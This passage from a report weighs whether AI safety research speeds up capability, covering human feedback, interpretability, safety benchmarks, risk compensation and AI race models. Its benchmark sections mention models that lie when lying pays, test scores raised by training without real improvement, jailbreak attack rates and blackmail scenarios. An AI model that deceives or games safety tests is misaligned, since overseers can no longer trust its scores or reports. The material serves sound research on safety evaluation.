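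OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. Lightman moved on to that project, and in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* he recalls a model trained with the new reinforcement learning method beating "any of our bespoke systems" on math. The step-by-step grader was presumably one of those systems. If so, o1 drew more on the people and experience from the earlier work than on its technique. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former research head Bob McGrew says that reasoning methods spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months.

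Researchers are still developing step-level grading. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains graders that judge both the current step and the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some researchers have extended step-level graders to AI agents, where it is often unclear whether a single action was right, and others have replaced human labelers with formal proof tools. Any of these approaches could become important again if developers run out of problems with answers that are easy to check.

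### Interpretability and the design of new models

Some people hope interpretability will let them notice if a model is planning something its developers would not want. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a mechanism they called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. If a story has already mentioned Dr. Okafor, the next "Dr." makes "Okafor" more likely. The researchers argued that induction heads explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

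People designing new kinds of models soon found this useful. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which compare each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Some other models use less computation by carrying forward a running summary of the text, but in 2022 they were noticeably worse at language. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and their colleagues at Stanford tested two of these models on an artificial task based on induction heads. They scored 36% and 7%, while a transformer scored 100%. The group then designed a new component, H3, which also scored 100% and nearly matched transformers on real text.

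Dao and Albert Gu used an induction task again in 2023 when they introduced Mamba, a faster successor. By 2025 IBM and Nvidia were both releasing language models that combined Mamba layers with ordinary transformer layers, mainly to handle long texts more efficiently. Interpretability research clearly contributed to these commercial products.

Research on induction heads probably saved the designers some time, but anyone comparing the two weaker models with transformers would have noticed that they were bad at copying from earlier text. The Stanford group also used associative recall, a test that requires a similar skill and dates back to at least 2014. The weaker models scored 86% and 78% on it, so the induction task exposed their problem much more clearly. The later improvements in speed came from other work.

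Safety researchers cited H3 in a 2023 debate over whether to keep publishing interpretability work. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that there was no general answer. They suggested that researchers show findings with obvious uses for capability to a few trusted people first, and publish the rest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported interpretability but thought researchers should stop publishing if they came to understand models well enough to advance the frontier. Supporters of openness argued that a young field needed students and outside critics, and that companies were improving their models mostly by trial and error anyway. The known spillovers have been modest so far, which favors the case for publishing. But Soares was worried about better interpretability than anyone had in 2023, so H3 is only weak evidence against his view.

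### Tests that become training targets

Companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or working for long periods without supervision. Developers can use these tests to make models more capable by training on the questions, writing similar ones, or using the scores to choose between training methods. A good shared test can speed up a whole field, as DARPA's speech programs showed.

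SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix, is probably the clearest example. OpenAI published it in 2024, after paying software developers to weed out the faulty problems in an older academic test. The work came from its Preparedness team, which looks for dangerous capabilities and used the test to track how well models could act on their own. AI companies were soon advertising their scores on it, and *DeepSeek-R1* includes it among its standard evaluations. Programming ability is so valuable that companies would have competed on some other test if OpenAI had not cleaned up this one, so the direct effect was probably just to give them a more reliable target.

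A test can easily turn into training data. Lightman and colleagues needed more math problems for their human labelers, so they moved 4,500 from the test set of a well-known collection into the training set and kept 500 for testing. They disclosed this fully and did nothing improper. But anyone who trains on those labels and then reports a score on the full original test set will overstate how good the model is.

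The risk has grown since companies began training models on problems with checkable answers. To train R1 on coding problems, DeepSeek ran the model's programs against test cases and rewarded the model when they passed. A dangerous-capability test with automatic scoring also has a task and a grader, so a developer could use it for training almost unchanged.

The number of tasks in such tests is still small. DeepSeek trained the early version of R1 for 10,400 steps with 32 problems in each, going through its collection about 1.6 times. That implies roughly 208,000 different problems:

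10,400 × 32 / 1.6 = 208,000

HCAST, which the evaluation group METR built to measure how well AI agents work on their own, has 189 software tasks, less than 0.1% as many. The comparison is a little unfair, since an AI model can learn more from a task that takes a person several hours than from a contest problem. But AI companies also write or buy large numbers of such tasks, so a public safety test would seldom be their only source of something they needed.

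Training on a test doesn't always improve what the test is supposed to measure. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios resembling their blackmail test, the models scored better on the test but no better on separate audits of their behavior. The training had mostly made the test less informative. But training on tasks similar to a hacking test might well teach a model some real hacking. Publishing a test of a dangerous skill therefore carries more spillover risk than publishing a test of good behavior, although both lose their value as tests once developers train on them.

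### Robustness and security

Robustness research tries to make models withstand deliberate attacks, such as prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. Much of it adds restrictions that tend to reduce capability slightly. Image classifiers trained to resist deceptive pictures, for example, usually become slightly less accurate on normal ones. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. These filters are separate from the model, so they don't make it more capable. They cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but the system needed about 24% more computing and refused harmless requests slightly more often.

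Some security work reduces capability on purpose. In 2026 Anthropic published a method for keeping a model's knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses in separate modules that the developer can switch off. A company might give vetted virologists the full model and everyone else a version with less knowledge of virology. Protecting a model's parameters from theft also slows the spread of capability, since a thief gets the whole model without training one.

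There are exceptions. Researchers at Google found in 2019 that deceptive pictures, used in the right way, could also make an image classifier more accurate on normal ones. Systems that find security flaws for defenders to fix will also find them for attackers. And a company can trust an AI agent with its email if the agent ignores malicious instructions on web pages, which would probably speed up deployment even if the model were no more capable.

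### Ranking the areas

The ranking below is a judgment about how much each area has added to AI capability beyond what others would have produced at about the same time. It leaves out the effects of faster deployment. The first two places are fairly secure. Tests rank above step-by-step supervision because they are becoming more useful for training, while at least one leading developer tried step-by-step supervision and stopped. If it returns as a standard method, the order should change.

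| Rank | Area | Capability that followed | Likely spillover | Would it have come anyway? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human feedback | Chatbots that follow instructions, and experience with reinforcement learning on language models | Large | Probably, months to a year later | Strong that it made models more useful, weak on the delay |
| 2 | AI feedback | Cheap training data for general helpfulness | Medium | Probably, within months | Good on its adoption, but nobody has isolated its effect |
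| 3 | Dangerous-capability tests | Shared targets and ready-made training tasks | Small to medium, and growing | Mostly, since companies make their own | Weak, mainly individual examples |
| 4 | Step-by-step supervision | Better selection of math solutions | Medium in 2023, small now | Very likely, since companies wanted better math | Strong for the 2023 gain, fair for the small role today |
| 5 | Interpretability | A useful test for designing cheaper models | Small so far | Probably, somewhat later | Good on the link, weak on its importance |
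| 6 | Robustness and security | Occasional gains in accuracy, often a small loss | Close to zero, sometimes negative | Mostly | Fair for filters, weak for the rest |

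## Measuring whether research improves safety or capability

Ranking research areas by their past spillovers requires knowing how the research turned out, but funders have to choose between projects before there are any results. Applicants may also describe capability work as safety work to win a safety grant. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, and it lists grant applications among the causes. It also introduces a way to find the safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that make this practice easy.

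### The capability factor

Models that do well on one general test usually do well on others, so a safety test might partly measure the same general ability. To check this, Ren and colleagues first tested 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as math, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had an average of 0 and the same spread.

They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores that differs most from model to model. If z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark, and w is the weight that the method gives to that benchmark, then:

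capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, it correlated closely with the amount of computing used to train them.

Finally, they ranked the chat models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such rankings agree. With n models and no ties, it is:

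ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The five models in this table are invented. With only two general tests, each gets a weight of 0.71.

| Invented model | Math | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Refusing harmful requests |
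|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 55 | −1.9 | 40 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −1.1 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 75 | 0.3 | 62 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.5 | 58 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 90 | 2.2 | 80 | 50 |

The models rank in almost the same order on the quiz as on the capability score, with only C and D swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For refusing harmful requests, the squared differences add up to 24, and ρ is −0.2. A developer could therefore expect to do better on the quiz just by building a more capable model, but not on the refusal test.

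The real safety benchmarks varied just as much. These are some of the correlations for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes what most people consider wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
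| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to get around its safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
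| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge that would help make bioweapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues counted a correlation below 0.40 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. They don't seem to have favored their own work. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, helped create both ETHICS, which did badly by this standard, and MACHIAVELLI, which did well.

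A small change in scoring can decide whether a benchmark tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is always 50% sure and right half the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time is no better calibrated but scores 0.09, because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

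### What a correlation across models can show

The finding describes how safety scores usually change as developers build more capable models. It does not mean that half of safety research makes AI more capable. A funder wants to know what one project would change, and that can differ from the overall pattern. A researcher might find a way to improve TruthfulQA scores that does nothing for math or coding. Somebody working on jailbreaks, where safety scores correlate only weakly with capability, might discover a faster way to train models.

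A high correlation suggests that a project added little to safety, since more capable models would probably have made the same gain anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models improve. This is sensible if the benchmark measures the right thing, but a model could get better at TruthfulQA's questions and still lie about its own actions. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The study also left out interpretability and some other fields that had no well-established benchmarks.

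*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarized the paper on the forum LessWrong, where readers raised further objections. A commenter called shash42 pointed out that newer models may be more capable and also have more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together without either causing the other. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their newest models, the correlation for weapons tests would become positive without any change to the tests. Researchers could also make a benchmark look more independent of capability by choosing models with a lot of safety training.

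adamk, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and might not hold for later ones. He suggested comparing only models that developers had trained in similar ways, and called the correlations a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist.

Base models have had little or no safety training, so their results give some idea of how much this objection matters. Their TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability, which means safety training can't explain most of that link. Safety training may matter much more for jailbreaks, where the correlation was −0.79 for base models but only −0.31 for chat models. Developers may have trained their more capable chat models to refuse harmful requests, which hid part of the underlying trend.

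Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought the size of the improvement mattered more than the correlation. If the best model beats the worst by only one point, nobody can present a bigger model as a safety breakthrough, even if the rankings agree closely. adamk accepted that the paper should have explained this better, and said it used correlations mainly to have one standard measure for every benchmark.

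### Later studies

Later evidence supports the general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that every pair of capability benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The benchmarks included some based on economically useful work.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same thing agreed with one another. Capability tests did, but safety tests often did not. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same kind, although the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The main results were similar for models from before and after October 2024.

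BBQ, a test of bias, can also measure reasoning ability. In one example, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

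Desai and colleagues also found that tests with the same scoring format tended to give similar results, especially when another AI model graded the answers. In some analyses, the format mattered more than the subject. This is a problem for the capability factor, since most of the general benchmarks behind it have fixed right answers. A safety test that uses an AI grader could look independent of capability partly because of its scoring format.

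The choice of models can matter just as much. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. Among the first nine models tested, the ability to recognize safe records had a correlation of 0.85 with a general knowledge test. Among 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. R-Judge's official score had a correlation of 0.76 with the same knowledge test. A program that labels every record "unsafe" also gets an official score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

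Wang and colleagues also compared models from the same developer, much as adamk had suggested, using a larger group of 41 models. The average correlation with capability was −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, but correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others. This is weak evidence because they had only a few models from each developer, but a developer's choices may matter more to these kinds of safety than capability does.

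Researchers can also design a test to separate safety from capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put each model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, then asked neutral questions about the same fact several times to find out what the model believed. They counted the first statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief, even if the belief was wrong. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A developer could still game this test, because a model that dodges every question never lies and gets a perfect honesty score.

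### Testing one project on one model

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), published before the safetywashing study, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a more direct test in which researchers would measure how much their method improves a safety score and how much it changes general capability scores. They called capability spillovers "capabilities externalities" and wanted projects to improve the ratio of safety to capability.

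A funder could apply this test to two copies of one base model. The researchers would train one with their new method and the other in the ordinary way, using the same amount of computing, and then run both on the same benchmarks. Because the copies differ only in the training method, the test can show what the method caused, which a correlation across models cannot. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests a related check on the benchmarks. If giving a model a different personality changes its safety score but not its general-knowledge score, the safety benchmark is probably measuring something besides capability.

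A literal ratio would be hard to use, because it becomes enormous when capability barely changes. Subtraction works better:

extra safety gain = ΔS − b × ΔC

ΔS and ΔC are the differences in safety and capability between the two copies, and b is how many points the safety score usually rises for each point of capability. Suppose b is 2 and two projects each raise safety by 6 points. If the first raises capability by 1 point, its extra safety gain is 6 − (2 × 1) = 4 points. If the second raises capability by 3 points, it has no extra gain, because safety usually rises by 6 points with that much added capability. The funder should also look at ΔC by itself, because a project with a large extra safety gain could still make AI much more capable.

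The result depends on which general tests the funder chooses. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tests, so a funder using only those tests would have missed the best-known capability spillover from safety research. The funder also needs to test how well the model follows instructions, writes code and completes long tasks. Even with these tests, the funder would miss spillovers from research that doesn't change the model, such as the discovery of induction heads.

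Researchers can game the comparison by training the ordinary copy badly, or by training the new one on questions like those in the safety test. They can also hide a capability gain by using a short test. If two equally good models each get about half the answers right on a 100-question test, luck alone can easily put their scores up to 14 points apart. With 10,000 questions, that gap shrinks to about 1.4 points. A report of "no significant change in capability" therefore means little unless it also gives the size of gain the test could have detected.

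Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep comparing methods on the same model if a safety score becomes popular and improving capability is an easy way to raise it. Early research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted images used scores that adjusted for general accuracy, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the adjustment into the benchmark, as the calibration error measure does.

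### Reuse and forecasts

Some spillovers only appear when other people use the work. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) traced research papers on responsible AI into US patents and code on GitHub. A funder could similarly count the capability papers and products that use a safety project's results. This would have revealed the role of induction heads in designing more efficient models, and DeepSeek's use of Anthropic's AI feedback method.

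The responsible AI study deliberately left out why people cited a paper, but a funder would need to know, because some papers use a safety method to build a better model while others only mention it in the introduction. Companies also keep much of their work secret, so the count would miss some of the most important uses. Grantees could easily game the count, for instance by publishing their most useful trick in a separate paper that doesn't mention the grant. The count also favors obscure projects, because a project that nobody reads has no recorded spillovers.

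Reuse takes years to appear, so it is more useful for choosing the next grant than the current one. Before funding a project, the funder could ask several experts for the probability of specific outcomes, such as whether the method will raise a coding score by more than 2 points, or whether a major developer will report using it within two years. The funder could later use the Brier score to check whose forecasts were good. An expert who gave a 20% chance to an outcome that then happened would score (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, compared with 0.04 if it had not happened.

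The funder would most like to know whether somebody else would have produced the same capability within a year without the grant. Nobody can check this directly once the project has funding. Following up on similar proposals that the funder rejected would help a little, but those proposals may have been weaker from the start.

Ren and colleagues list plausible arguments for and against most of the research areas they studied and conclude that such arguments are a poor guide to the measured correlations. But they did not ask anyone to predict the correlations in advance, so they did not test how well people can forecast them. Experts may also have friends or rivals among the applicants. If a panel knows that nobody will check its forecasts for rejected projects, it can block a proposal with an exaggerated warning without hurting its forecasting score.

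### A written risk assessment

For spillovers that are hard to measure, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own paper. Eight of its 15 questions cover how the work might make advanced AI safer, including whether it would still help if companies were under pressure to cut corners. Six more cover the balance between safety and capability. In these, researchers describe a way their work could speed up AI, and say whether it advances tasks that ordinary AI researchers already work on or general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness and following clear instructions. They also say whether people with more education or higher cognitive ability tend to be better at the skill being studied, and whether the safety gain comes from making AI more capable.

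Training from human feedback would clearly have been flagged as improving capability, since it makes models more helpful and better at following instructions. Months before ChatGPT's release, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that training models on users' preferences would predictably make them more capable, because users prefer smarter models. They were right, though the prediction was made easier by existing examples of language models trained this way. They also argued that safety researchers have plenty of problems to study without advancing capability, and can leave that to others. Christiano's defense of his work on human feedback depends on the opposite view, that some safety problems can't be studied until somebody has built the basic method.

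The sheet's weakness is that researchers judge their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in examples for five papers, including some of their own. For one, on moral behavior in text games, they disclosed that they had modified a popular software library to make GPT-2 generate text more efficiently. They did not check the box for advancing general goals, because other tools already offered similar speedups. That seems fair for such a small change, but a researcher with a much larger spillover could use the same excuse, and a funder would often need an outside expert to check it.

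## When a safety program raises risk and when it lowers it

A safety project can speed up AI indirectly, by helping developers sell their existing models and spend the income on better ones. The size of this effect depends partly on who buys the models. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a think-tank paper, predicts that governments and businesses will be more cautious than consumers, who often can't tell how safe a product is. Better safety would therefore mostly increase sales to governments and businesses. Companies also use their models internally, and that use doesn't depend on reassuring customers.

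More sales can pay for more research. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one leading developer's accounts, which show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that company earned an extra $1 billion from a safety method and spent half of it on computing, about $365 million would, at that share, go to research, training and other internal uses.

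But nobody seems to have measured how much of this revenue depends on safety research. Most of the growth probably came from models becoming more capable. Investors also fund AI companies long before customers do, so an extra sale may not change the research budget much.

### Risk compensation

People often act more boldly when something protects them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to mandatory safety equipment by driving less carefully. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes a review from 2000, which found that people do this in some settings but not others. It depends on whether they notice the safety measure, how much they think it protects them, whether they have a reason to change their behavior, and how much control they have over the risk. On all four counts, an AI company looks more likely than a driver to take more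 risks in response. It knows which safety methods it uses, tests how well they work, has rivals to beat, and decides when to release its models.

An invented developer shows how compensation can cancel a safety gain. Suppose that it can choose any level of performance p, and that each point of performance adds a fixed amount k to the chance of a disaster. It earns p if all goes well and loses D in a disaster:

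expected payoff = (1 − kp) × p − kp × D

The developer does best by choosing the performance at which:

risk of disaster = kp = (1 − kD) / 2

If k is 1% and the developer does not care about disasters (D = 0), it chooses 50 points of performance and a 50% risk. If safety researchers then halve k, the developer moves up to 100 points and the risk stays at 50%.

A more careful developer, with D = 50, starts at 25 points and a 25% risk. When k halves, it moves to 75 points and the risk rises to 37.5%. This developer reacts more strongly because fear of a disaster was holding it back, and the safety research removed much of that fear.

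The result changes if nobody yet knows how to build a system above, say, 60 points. Halving k then cuts the careless developer's risk from 50% to 30%, because the developer can't use the rest of the safety gain to improve performance further. The careful developer also stops at 60 points, so its risk rises only from 25% to 30%. If researchers halve k again, the risk falls to 15% for both.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe found a similar pattern in a 2022 model of competing companies, which Modeling Cooperation explains in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*. In the model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. Safety research may do the most good when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already building the most powerful systems they can. If companies are fairly careful, only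 very large safety improvements are sure to help.

In this model, total risk can rise only under restrictive assumptions. The safety method has to work at every level of performance, as it does for the invented developer, and the model has to use a particular formula to determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. However, the model leaves out the possibility that safety research also helps developers build more powerful systems. If the research that halved k also raised the limit from 60 points to 80, the careless developer's risk would fall only to 40%.

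### Races

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early and influential model of an AI race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids a disaster with probability s. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and losing to a team that avoids a disaster is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

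Suppose everyone knows how skilled the teams are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e) × s. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. The leader has to keep s low enough that undercutting isn't worthwhile, so the highest safety it can afford is:

s = Δ / e (but never more than 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, teams knowing more about one another's abilities can each make the race more dangerous. Later work by Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager found that openness usually reduces the risk, except in very competitive races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

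The formula has no term for safety research, but we can add one. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by z units instead of one, the leader's safety level becomes Δ / (e × z). Halving z doubles that level from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Safety research therefore works very well in this race, while for the invented developer it was useless or harmful. It works here because a team gains nothing from performance beyond what it needs to win, so when safety lowers the score less, the leader adds more safety. AI companies can earn more from a better model even when they are ahead, which makes them more like the invented developer.

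There is some evidence that real people respond to competition this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a two-player game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Players in a game don't have a company's lawyers or safety staff, so this result is only suggestive.

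In Armstrong's race, nobody can wait until the technology is better understood. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds that option to a race between two states. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A state that masters the technology can use it without danger. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e.

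In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts slightly ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, neither state uses it. They wait, and deploy the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up. If the chance of disaster is below about 17%, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have.

Working through the example with the paper's numbers gives the total chance that the race ends in disaster:

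| Chance of disaster per use of the most powerful version | What the states do | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Wait, then use the weaker version if they draw level | About 4% |
| 15% | Deploy the most powerful version at once | About 16% |
| 10% | Deploy the most powerful version at once | About 11% |

Making the technology safer therefore quadruples the total risk at first, and further improvements then bring it down again. Stafford and colleagues always assume that the states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome, so the jump doesn't come from picking the worst case. They also find that safety research is more likely to help when rivals are bitter, because they would have used the dangerous version anyway. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh with a similar implication, in which two firms can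 keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

More generally, if a safety method cuts the risk of each use by a fraction x, total risk rises when use grows by more than x / (1 − x). A method that makes each use 40% safer therefore raises total risk if use grows by more than two-thirds. That is a large increase for a product already on sale everywhere, but not for one that its developer has been holding back.

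Developers sometimes hold back models they consider dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public after finding that it could discover a dangerous number of unknown security flaws. Better safeguards against misuse would make such a model easier to release, which would be good if the safeguards worked as well as the company believed. The danger is greatest when a safety method looks more reliable than it is, because the developer then takes on more risk than it intended.

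Compensation also depends on who acts last. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that if a developer has already fixed its own safety work and the capability of its model, any safety work by outsiders adds to the total. Developers can compensate only if they have time to respond, and a public program that runs for years and publishes its results gives them plenty.

### Cheaper computing

Governments can also help developers by paying for computing, which developers can use for safety, performance or both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled what happens when the price falls. In their model, performance p depends on the computing that a developer spends on performance, Xₚ, while safety s depends on the computing it spends on safety, Xₛ, and on how powerful the system is:

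p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A and B are constants. Safety is measured as odds, so a developer with s = 9 has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. The developer with better performance is more likely to win, but everyone loses if any developer causes a disaster.

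If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by n, its safety odds change by a factor of n^(α − θβ). Cheaper computing therefore makes identical developers less safe when:

θ > α / β

If α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, and two developers each buy four times as much computing and divide it in the same proportions as before, each developer's safety odds fall by half, from 9 to 4.5. The chance that both avoid a disaster falls from 81% to 67%. If θ were only 0.5, the odds would rise by about 40%. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by computer for many values but did not prove them, and nobody knows what θ is for real AI systems.

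They also tested subsidizing only one company. A big enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the winner can be careful without losing its lead. This assumes the company wants only to win and has no reason to build a more powerful system once it is safely ahead. A smaller subsidy can do harm, even when it goes to a company that is somewhat more careful than its rival, because the rival takes less care in order to keep up. A government that gives general computing time to its favorite AI company could easily have this effect. Computing time that only outside safety researchers can use is much less of a problem, since they aren't competing.

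### A break-even rule

These models are mostly about how developers react to safer or cheaper technology. A funder also has to consider the capability that a program produces directly. The following rule combines some of these effects. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any published model. A program lowers risk when:

a × s > b × c × (1 − d) × (1 + m)

- s and c are the safety and capability gained per dollar.
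- a is how much a unit of safety lowers risk, and b is how much a unit of capability raises it.
- d is the share of the capability that would have come anyway.
- m is the extra private research that the program draws in, as a fraction of its own effect on capability.

Suppose a program produces one unit of safety and half a unit of capability per dollar, and each unit of capability leads private research to add another half unit. Then s = 1, c = 0.5 and m = 0.5. If 80% of the capability would have been developed anyway, the right-hand side is b × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.15b. The program then lowers risk if a unit of capability does less than 6.7 times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. If none of the capability would have been developed anyway, that threshold falls to 1.33 times.

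The limit changes a good deal with the assumptions. This table shows how many times larger than a the harm b can be before the program raises risk, keeping s = 1 and c = 0.5:

| Share that would have come anyway (d) | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 13.3 |

The value of m is mostly a guess. Studies disagree on whether public research increases private spending in the long run, so m could even be negative. But d usually matters more. Increasing d from 0 to 0.95 raises the limit 20-fold, while reducing m from 2 to 0 only triples it.

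### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts a program's safety gains in full. If half of those gains would have happened anyway, the limit falls from 6.7 to 3.3. If developers then offset half of the remaining gain by taking more risks, it falls to 1.7. A program well within the original limit could therefore be close to break-even.

The rule also leaves out the effect of extra sales when a project adds no capability of its own. If c = 0, the right-hand side is zero no matter how much private money the project attracts. But suppose each dollar spent on a security filter leads companies to spend an extra 50 cents on capability research, which yields half a unit of capability per dollar. Each dollar spent on the filter then indirectly adds 0.25 units of capability, and the limit is 4.

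Thresholds are harder to include. Suppose a company will deploy a system only if it thinks the chance of a disaster is below 10%. A safety project that cuts the chance from 30% to 20% has no immediate effect on risk, because the company won't deploy the system either way. A later project cuts the chance from 12% to 8%, so the company deploys and the actual risk rises from zero to 8%. A third project makes the deployed system safer and lowers the risk again. A funder who judged each project by the average effect would get all three wrong. But the first project may make the third possible.

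Gan models a period of rapid progress with two kinds of danger. One builds up with every month that a dangerous system exists, and the other comes with each step up in capability, however quickly developers take it. Going faster leaves fewer months for the first danger to build up, but also less time for safety research before the next step. So b depends on timing, and it could be negative if waiting is dangerous enough.

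In Gan's model, early safety research is worth more because it protects against everything that comes later. The chance of catastrophe in his baseline scenario is 75%. Moving some computing from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts that to 51%. These figures follow from assumptions about how dangerous AI is, so they are not forecasts. But they suggest that a dollar spent on safety research now could be worth more than one spent in five years, even if both have the same capability spillover.

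### How much capability would have come anyway

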